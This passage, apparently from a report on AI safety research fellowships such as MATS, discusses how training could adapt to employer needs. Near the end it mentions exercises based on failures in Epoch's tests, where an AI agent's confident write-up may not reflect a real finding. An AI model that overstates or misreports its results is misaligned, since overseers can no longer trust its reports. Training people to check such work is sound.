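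The projects themselves show less sign of change. Employers suggested having fellows work on shared computing clusters and in large codebases, where they would propose changes and coordinate with other engineers. This would give them practice judging code they hadn't written, which is a growing part of an engineer's job. Employers also wanted fellows to learn more about forecasting, the economics of computing power and which threats are plausible, so they could choose better questions.

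MATS's track for founders and field-builders prepares people for work that employers expected AI to replace more slowly. Employers wanted more Amplifiers, MATS's term for people who manage projects and help others do more, and expected people skills to become more important. For fellows who stay in research, programmes could set exercises based on failures like those in Epoch's tests. A fellow might get an agent's code, results and confident write-up, and a day to work out whether the finding is real.
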